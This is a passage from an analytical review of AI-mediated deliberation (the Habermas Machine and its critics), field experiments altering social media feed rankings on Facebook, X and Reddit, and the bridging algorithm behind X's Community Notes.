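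Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their groups became no less divided. This suggests that reading what others think is not enough to reduce division. These people did not talk to each other, so the result cannot show that the machine works better than a discussion. It also does not show that the mediator has to be a machine. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the private mediation itself may be responsible.

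The researchers did not measure participants' feelings towards their opponents, including whether they came to respect or trust each other. Henrik Skaug Sætra criticises this omission in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, and asks whether the machine merely finds wording that leaves the underlying tension unchanged. The reported changes in position come from surveys at the end of each session, so nobody knows how long they lasted. The researchers also did not test whether people who endorsed a statement would later act on it, for example by supporting a compromise that required them to give something up.

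Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. They call it an open question whether a good proposal needs either, but note that an agreed policy may fail if the people who have to carry it out do not trust each other. In their surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. These results are reassuring about participants' experience but provide little evidence about affective polarisation.

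### The minority's share of the text

A mediator that seeks broad approval could write only for the majority. To check whether this happened, the researchers converted each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and placed it on a line between "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement's position on that line.

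Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, equal to their share, and 0.36 after the critiques. At the higher weight, a person in the minority had nearly 1.4 times as much influence as a person in the majority. The figures are approximate, because the position of a person's paragraph on the line explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

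Dissenters gained space in the final text, but their side lost members on balance. Depending on the experiment, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of divided discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. This does not necessarily indicate manipulation, because people may give way more readily once a text has acknowledged their objection. But a mediator could deliberately use the same concession to persuade them, and readers could not tell which had happened from the weight the text gave to dissenting views.

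### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing site. For a "virtual citizens' assembly" in April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Their endorsement of the statements was similarly high, and agreement within groups rose again.

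All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups moved in the same direction to some extent. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. There were weaker signs of movement in favour of national pride, a higher minimum wage and net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

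These shifts could mean that people in separate groups found the same arguments convincing, or that the machine was steering them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards agreement when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. They write in their summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is too strong for a null result from about 126 discussions. The check also compared statements by position alone, so it could not detect whether the machine put one side's case more attractively. The sessions left out the expert testimony that real assemblies hear. Every group in the assembly used the machine, and a second set of groups with human mediators and the same nine questions would have been far more informative.

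Participants may also have trusted the statements for the wrong reasons. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, argue that people may see the system as objective because they misunderstand choices its designers made, such as how it ranks statements. A participant might accept a statement as the neutral result of a calculation without knowing that two other reasonable calculations would each have produced a different one.

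### The critics and the 2026 replies

The most basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), grants that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), summarises the argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning with each other. Others object to seeking consensus in politics at all. A narrower complaint concerns the name. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), notes that Habermas wanted participants to be open to agreement, not obliged to reach it, and even called consensus "unattainable".

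Tessler and colleagues address this point without naming the critics. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could record both agreement and disagreement, and so set the agenda for the next meeting or a vote. That would answer much of the objection if the machine reliably wrote such statements. However, the version they tested favoured statements that people would endorse, so one that openly described an unresolved disagreement would have to win more approval than ones that played it down.

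Palomo Hernández also argues that technical choices conceal political ones, beginning with the agenda. A language model generated the questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked whether it would be good to "further" increase corporation tax, which implies that it has already gone up a lot. Participants could write and rate, but they could not propose a question, challenge the procedure or argue with each other. This criticism applies more to the experiment than to the tool, as Palomo Hernández partly concedes, because a council could let residents choose the questions.

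The criticism that the machine applies a utilitarian idea of fairness fits a 2022 predecessor, which could pick the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but not the current machine, which uses the Schulze method. The broader point still holds, because someone at DeepMind had to choose between rules that can produce different winners. In practice, the results may differ less often than the power station example suggests. According to Palomo Hernández, the predecessor's designers argued that protecting the most dissenting member would have led to similar results.

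Tessler and colleagues replied in 2026 that a separate counting rule at least makes the choice visible and adjustable, so an organiser could, for example, give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing people the model's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. They acknowledge that the 2024 system had no way to ensure that its candidate statements covered the range of opinion, apart from a ban on exact duplicates. The reward model may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and a fair count would not stop its errors from misrepresenting them.

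Tessler and colleagues have less of an answer to misreporting. The machine treats what people write as their real opinion. Someone who wanted to pull the statement in one direction could write a more extreme opinion than they hold, or pose as a dissenter at the critique stage, when minority views carried extra weight. The experiments gave people little reason to try this, since no decision depended on the result, but a planning dispute would give them one. Tessler and colleagues expect that some users would learn to manipulate the system after repeated use. They do not yet have a safeguard, but recommend that researchers deliberately attack the system to learn how it can be manipulated, and look for rules that reward honesty.

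### Larger crowds, and maps instead of drafts

The researchers tested the machine only on groups of up to five, but its main attraction is that it might handle thousands. Tessler and colleagues worry that one statement for a thousand people would be bland and hard to check. They propose dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. This makes each step easier to inspect, but the outcome depends more on the counting rule. If a bare majority prevailed at each stage, a view could win with the support of only 216 people out of a thousand, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

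Polis, an older online platform, avoids the problem by not drafting a common text. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike, and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. In the dispute over the power station, it might show that one group fears accidents and another fears climate change, but that both favour a dismantling fund paid in advance. Polis handles reasons poorly, because a vote does not record why someone cast it. Somebody else also has to write the policy, and has discretion in how to do it.

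Some researchers are automating the participants as well. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user once and can then join debates on the user's behalf, writing opinions and ranking statements under the Schulze method. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic (0.65). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, but it suggests that some of the agreement on such a platform comes from the language models rather than their users.

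### Who agrees to take part

Everyone in the DeepMind experiments had already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans whether they would want to join a public deliberation. Each person read about six tasks involved in running one, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. An AI would perform three of the tasks, chosen at random, and a human would perform the other three.

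People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task, by 0.30 points on the answer scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected the deliberation to be of lower quality, by just over 0.2 standard deviations. These average effects are small, and they varied between people. Those who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, or who thought it could have a personality or morals, showed little or no reluctance. People were especially wary of AI for summarising and combining opinions, which is all the Habermas Machine does, and minded it least for fact-checking, where its reliability is more doubtful.

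The respondents only read descriptions, and people's stated willingness to take part is a weak predictor of whether they attend. Experience might win some of them over, as it seems to have done with AI facilitators in live chats. But most people invited to a citizens' assembly will have no such experience, so, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue, their first impression decides whether they come.

If people who distrust AI stay away, the machine cannot take their objections into account, and the remaining group may agree more easily simply because they are absent. The usual remedy, recruiting by age, education and region, may not help, because this reluctance does not follow the familiar social divides. The distortion would be worst on questions about technology, such as whether a town should accept a new data centre. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit, or offer a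 human mediator to anyone who prefers one, although human mediators would reduce the savings from using a machine.

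## Field experiments on social media feeds

Everyone who opens a social media site gets a designed feed, so ranking reaches people who would never volunteer for a citizens' assembly, a chatbot or a mediator. A single change to the code can alter what millions of people read. The experiments below also relied on volunteers, but most participants used their own accounts and read real posts, often for weeks or months.

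### The Meta studies of 2020

The best-known early tests took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users. Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and in another experiment showed people fewer reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Stray and colleagues describe the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation.

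*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chronological feed did substantially change the political content people saw, and that they used the platforms less. These results fit poorly with the theory that feeds polarise people by surrounding them with their own side.

Experiments that showed people more opposing views had already produced conflicting results. Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on Twitter could increase polarisation. But when Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they would normally disagree with, polarisation fell by about one point on a feeling thermometer.

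Researchers could run the 2020 studies only with Meta's agreement, an arrangement that a commentary in *Science* called "independence by permission". The chronological feed experiment was also limited because the algorithm had already been choosing posts for its users. It tested the effect of removing the algorithm and did not measure how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

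### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X made it possible to study both questions. In 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed ("Following"). That summer Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest on their usual feed.

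Switching on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. People who got the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

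Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other, so an effect of the same size should have been easier to detect. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on an index that combined partisanship with affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Political activists wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 per cent in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological one. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

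Suppose Tom has always used the chronological feed and now switches to the algorithm. He comes across activists he had never heard of and follows a few of them. If he later switches back, his chronological feed will include everything those few post, because it shows all the accounts he follows. Someone who has used the algorithm for years will have followed many such accounts, and switching the algorithm off does not unfollow them.

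The data fit this account. People switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those switched off it did not significantly change whom they followed. The researchers also compared people's chronological feeds, which show what they would see without the algorithm. Among people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts in these feeds that came from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched, a rise of 60 per cent. There was no such difference before the experiment.

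Meta's algorithm could therefore have shaped people's views years earlier, even though the experiment with a chronological feed found no effect. But nobody randomly assigned the accounts that people followed, so the X experiment cannot show how much of the shift in opinion came from them. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

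The change in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm pushed the parties further apart on these issues without making their supporters dislike each other more. A researcher who measured only affective polarisation would have missed the effect. The algorithm steered opinion only by choosing which human-written posts people saw.

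### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed orders posts by time, regardless of their content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved only posts expressing partisan animosity and left the rest of the feed as X had arranged it. They did this without X's help, using a browser extension. When a participant opened the "For you" feed on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered them and sent them back.

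The server identified the political posts, and an LLM then checked each one for eight attitudes that earlier research had treated as threats to democracy. These were hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, general distrust of people, unwillingness to mix with opponents, and biased judgement of political facts. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

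The 1,256 participants were studied for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were unaltered for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the server moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people would have to scroll a lot to reach them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds took the same three seconds or so to load.

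The published article reports that feelings towards the other party shifted by more than 2 points in each direction on a 100-point thermometer. The preprint, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives exact figures. People who saw hostile content less often became warmer by 2.11 points, and those who saw it more often became colder by 2.48. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be trivial or about twice the estimate. A fluke is less likely because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions.

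According to the preprint, exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in the first experiment and rose by only 23 per cent in the second, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. Perhaps the first few attacks on the other side have most of the effect. The inserted posts may also have been unusually effective because they matched the reader's politics. The intervals are so wide that the similarity could equally be a coincidence.

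Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed, which showed that the less hostile feed reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment ended, but the change in feelings towards the other party remained. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that no one knows how long that change lasted. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

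Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they had removed no posts because they were wary of concerns about censorship. But demoting posts for the attitudes they express is also moderation, and the difference between demotion and removal might not matter much to the people who wrote them if few users scroll far enough to see the posts.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

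The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray and colleagues, expanded the browser extension method to Facebook, Reddit and X and ran for six months around the 2024 election. The team chose three of its five algorithms through a competition with expert judges and selected the other two itself. Each algorithm had between 1,300 and 1,450 users, and a control group of about 2,700 people kept the platforms' own ranking.

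In the table, the figures for polarisation and experiences are in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation or worse experiences, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Affective polarisation | Reported experiences | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that scored high for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
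| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones an LLM expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
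| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

All five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, which is some evidence that the overall result is real, but the result is fragile. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level on its own. The preregistered index is significant at that level because it also includes questions about friendship. With a strict correction for ten outcomes, the polarisation result would no longer be significant, but the decline in reported experiences still would be.

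Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy for opponents, well-being and knowledge of the news. On a secondary measure, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Add News was meant to make people better informed, so its lack of effect on knowledge is odd. Participants who saw the extra news were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, yet their polarisation fell as much as anyone's. The extra news may have reduced polarisation by diluting the rest of the feed or through its calmer tone, but the experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

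The first two algorithms scored posts by their wording, using Perspective API, and not by who liked them. The simulated feed that Larooij and Törnberg called bridging did the same. Diverse Approval is closer to true bridging, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. However, it relied on GPT-4o-mini's predictions of what an average Democrat or Republican would value, which the team did not systematically check against real people. The differences between the algorithms' estimated effects are also small compared with the uncertainty of each estimate, so the table cannot be used to rank the algorithms.

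### Who took part and who paid

Fewer than 4 per cent of the more than 250,000 people who started the screening survey ended up in the sample. Of those, 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all had agreed to let researchers record what they read. The results may not hold for people who would refuse.

The high dropout matters less for the comparison between groups. Nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up, so the thousands who uninstalled the extension in the first week cannot have been reacting to a new algorithm. Later dropout could have biased the comparison, since only 5,700 people answered the survey before the election and 3,739 answered the one in January. But the treatment and control groups answered at almost the same rate, and Stray and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups.

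The extension worked only on computers, so it did not change what participants read on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. Recorded use averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit. Half the participants said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media, so for many of them the experiment changed only a small part of what they read.

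Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the experiment, specifically the two algorithms that used its Perspective API. Jigsaw staff built the classifiers and are among the authors, and the article declares no competing interests. One of the Jigsaw-funded algorithms was among the two in the experiment that had significant effects individually. The team had preregistered its outcomes and analysis, which limits how far a sponsor could influence the results, and the other Jigsaw-funded algorithm had no significant effect. Because Perspective is about to close, any platform wanting to use the successful algorithm would have to rebuild it with other classifiers.

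### Would a whole platform respond more?

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform would achieve more than their extension did, because it could also change the feed on phones and would have indirect effects that an experiment on scattered individuals cannot capture. Less polarised people share less polarising material, so their friends' feeds would improve too. Journalists, politicians and influencers might also change what they post if hostility stopped bringing them an audience.

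The argument about phones is fairly convincing, because a larger dose should have a larger effect. However, the two Piccardi experiments show that dose and effect may not be proportional. The effect on creators is much harder to predict. They would learn to satisfy whatever the algorithm measures, which is not always what its designers intended. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length. On a platform that rewarded such a score, people could gain an audience by writing longer comments, even insulting ones.

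The claims about duration also go beyond the evidence. The team's article *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The last survey took place three to four months after the new feeds began, while they were still running. That is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off, and much longer than most studies last. But nobody surveyed participants after they got their old feeds back. The published estimates also combine the pre-election and January surveys, so they do not show whether the effect was growing or shrinking.

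### Why the results differ

Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. appear to have reduced affective polarisation by changing feeds, while the Meta teams and Gauthier et al. appear not to have. The most likely reason is that sorting posts by date does little about hostile content. If a user follows three people who despise the other party, a chronological feed will show every insult those people post.

A chronological feed is usually somewhat less hostile than one that ranks posts by engagement. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), compared the first ten posts in each type of feed for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The engagement feed favoured posts that were more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers said that its posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Switching to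 a chronological feed reduces hostility moderately, but it also changes many other things, including showing more news and less entertainment. In contrast, Piccardi and colleagues cut participants' exposure to hostile posts by nine tenths and changed little else.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers weaker support for this explanation. The algorithm that also demoted hostile posts reduced polarisation more than the one that only promoted constructive ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Add News did as well as either without deliberately demoting any posts.

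Reordering a feed changes which posts people read only if they stop before the end. A referee raised this point about *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on the social network Bluesky. If three feeds arrange the same 100 posts differently, someone who reads all 100 sees the same content in each. This problem may matter less on X, where the supply of posts is practically endless.

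Imprecise estimates may explain part of the disagreement. The published p-values from Gauthier and colleagues imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations for switching the algorithm on, and slightly less for switching it off. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the Challenge's 0.027. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different indices, but the null result and the small effect need not contradict each other. Another referee of Brady's experiment warned that a design able to detect only effects of at least 0.10 standard deviations would probably be too small, because field studies of algorithms typically find much smaller effects and use samples at least ten times as large.

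Some of the difference may also come from the platforms. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the estimated effect on polarisation fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The smaller sample could explain the loss of significance but not the lower estimate, although the lower estimate may be due to chance. Most of the benefit may have come from improving X's unusually hostile feed. This would fit the Meta results and mean the same algorithms could have little effect on a calmer platform.

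### What platforms and users give up

Platforms rank posts largely to keep people engaged, so changing the ranking should reduce use somewhat. Switching on X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and the posts it selected had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. This gives companies a reason not to return to sorting posts by date.

Targeted changes seem to reduce engagement less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. However, likes and reposts were slightly lower among people whose feeds showed less hostility and slightly higher among those whose feeds showed more, as expected if hostility attracts engagement. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest drop in engagement.

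In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had more data on this question, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day (about 11 per cent), while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7 per cent) and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11 per cent). Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. Their results support this for X, but a 7 per cent loss of time would matter a great deal to Facebook, which sells advertising.

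These pooled figures also need some caution, because they are almost identical to those for the two Perspective algorithms alone. A simple average of all five gives a rise in time on X of only 0.13 minutes. The other three algorithms started about a month later. The statistical model compares people who were at the same stage on the same date, so many of the later users may have had nobody to be compared with. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so not all of these feeds increased use of X.

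People can spend more time on a platform without enjoying it more. Participants reported fewer useful or meaningful experiences and more negative ones, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have replaced ones people valued. The last explanation fits Add News less well, because it removed no posts, though it pushed others further down. Add News had the largest effect both in reducing polarisation and in worsening people's experiences, so a platform that cared about both would have to weigh one against the other.

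Engagement is also a poor guide to what people want to see. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who compared people's stated values with the posts in their feeds in the autumn of 2024. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. People often reply to posts that make them angry, so the algorithm showed them more such posts. The study was observational, and the researchers could not explain why the pattern was stronger among Democrats.

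X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in August 2026 that this was no longer true. He wrote that the previous month the company had given much more weight to predicted replies when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If that is accurate, this one change may have removed much of the hostile content that outside researchers had been trying to filter with browser extensions, and the experiments of 2023 and 2024 studied a feed that no longer exists. Beckwith quotes a commentary on the Piccardi study in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker had warned that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be relevant to X today. Bier gave no figures on whether the change had affected how users feel about their political opponents.

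## Observing deployed systems: Community Notes and Reddit after ChatGPT

Platforms usually change their rules for everyone at once, which leaves outside researchers without a control group, but researchers can still compare behaviour before and after the change. These comparisons cover far more people than a trial, often for years, so they can show how users adapt to a rule and what side effects it has. They provide weaker evidence of causation because other things change at the same time. These strengths and limits apply to studies of Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, and of political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT's release.

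### A score that rewards agreement across camps

Community Notes volunteers write short notes about posts and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Since the end of February 2022, a note has appeared under a post only when people who usually disagree have rated it well. This is bridging in the strict sense, unlike the feeds in the ranking experiments.

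*Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, models each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the quality of note n. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, so two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up far apart on the scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that the scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined.

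The note's score is iₙ alone, and it normally has to reach 0.40. Suppose someone posts that the planned nuclear power station will halve household bills. Note A calls this a lie by the nuclear lobby, note B links to the regulator's cost estimate, and each note gets 100 ratings. Opponents of nuclear power are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and supporters are at −1. These raters are strict, so μ and leniency add up to only 0.2 for each of them.

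| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who rate it helpful | 90 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| Supporters who rate it helpful | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Total approval | 90% | 70% |
| Viewpoint (fₙ) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality (iₙ) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Note A's average rating is 1 among opponents and 0 among supporters, so 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Solving these equations gives A a quality (iₙ) of 0.3 and a viewpoint (fₙ) of 0.5. Note B averages 0.7 on both sides, so its quality is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0. Only B appears under the post, although A has more approval. Under Twitter's original rule, which required about 84 per cent of ratings to be positive, only A would have appeared.

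The real calculation fits millions of ratings at once and penalises large values, with a penalty on quality five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. When either could explain a note's support, the calculation therefore attributes most of it to viewpoint. The penalty also lowers scores more when notes have few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that its effect is like adding about nine ratings that contribute nothing to the score. With 100 ratings, Note B's score falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 100/109, or 0.46, which is still enough for the note to be shown. With the same proportions but only 30 ratings, the score would be 0.5 × 30/39, or 0.38, and the note would stay hidden.

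### Less divided raters, but harsher ones

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asked whether the new rule also changed how people rated. They compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after it. After Twitter's usual filters removed notes and raters with too few ratings, 4,139 notes remained from the first period and 4,666 from the second. The paper's abstract gives a total of 4,367 contributors, which adds the contributors from each period and so counts anyone active in both twice.

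The "polarization" in the title is a pattern among raters and notes. Bertani and colleagues did not measure public opinion or feelings about political opponents. They first fitted the rating model to each period and compared the estimated viewpoints. If raters form two camps, the distribution of fᵤ has two humps. These humps became less distinct after the switch. The share of raters below any given viewpoint differed by at most about 13 percentage points before and after the switch, and the maximum difference for notes was 14 points. This is a moderate change, and the distribution for raters still had two humps at the end of the study.

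The researchers also built a network of who rated whose notes, with positive links for mostly helpful ratings and negative links for mostly unhelpful ones. Their alignment score is higher the more neatly the network splits into two opposing camps, compared with the same network after its positive and negative links are shuffled. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative links rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Contributors became more critical of each other, but their criticism followed camp lines less closely, so whether polarisation decreased depends on the measure. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the platform's incentives made people harsher. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdict, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources.

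Twitter announced the switch together with an expansion of the programme, so the new algorithm may not have caused all of the changes. The number of raters before filtering more than doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, and the newcomers could have diluted the old camps. When Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who had rated in both periods, the maximum difference in raters' viewpoints fell from 13 to 9 points and that in notes' viewpoints from 14 to 7, though both remained statistically significant. The changes in the network became larger. Newcomers therefore explain some of the change but probably not all of it.

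This check cannot rule out a change in what people were arguing about. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and raters may have divided less neatly over the war than over American party politics. But a banner told contributors that majority rule no longer applied, so they had a reason to adapt. A randomised trial would have been difficult because each note has a single score based on everyone's ratings, so Twitter could not easily have applied the new rule to only half the contributors.

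There is less evidence that notes got better. Bertani and colleagues had 160 notes judged by ten outsiders each. Notes from the second period scored higher, at 28.8 against 15.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155). The sample was also drawn from all notes, displayed or not, so it cannot show whether the algorithm selects better ones.

### Strong effects on sharing, too late for most of it

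A displayed note seems to reduce sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system at X, cites two outside studies. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that a note reduced a post's spread by 62 per cent and roughly doubled the odds that its author would delete it. The researchers did not assign notes at random, and interest in a post may already be fading when its note appears, so these figures depend on how well they estimated what would have happened without a note.

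The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller because notes arrive late. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, half of the notes displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes typically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had already occurred. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46 per cent, the post loses about 9 per cent of its total spread.

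X displayed only 10.7 per cent of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta, which adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025, displays 6 per cent. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in data up to January 2025, only 7.9 per cent of notes qualified for display, although nearly 60 per cent of ratings were "helpful".

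Some notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every requirement of the core model except the 0.40 score. A third of them would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44 per cent of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

Other notes fail because the two sides disagree about them. During the 2024 American election, X displayed 6.9 per cent of election-related notes, compared with 14.7 per cent of all notes in the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction in Britain, France and Germany. By contrast, 39 per cent of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. In June 2026 a false claim spread on X that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of a batch of 24,000 votes. Users wrote fifty notes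 to correct it, but none reached the threshold, as DiResta describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. A bridging rule prevents one camp from correcting the other on its own, but it also means that few notes appear on posts whose facts the camps dispute, which are often the posts that matter most for polarisation.

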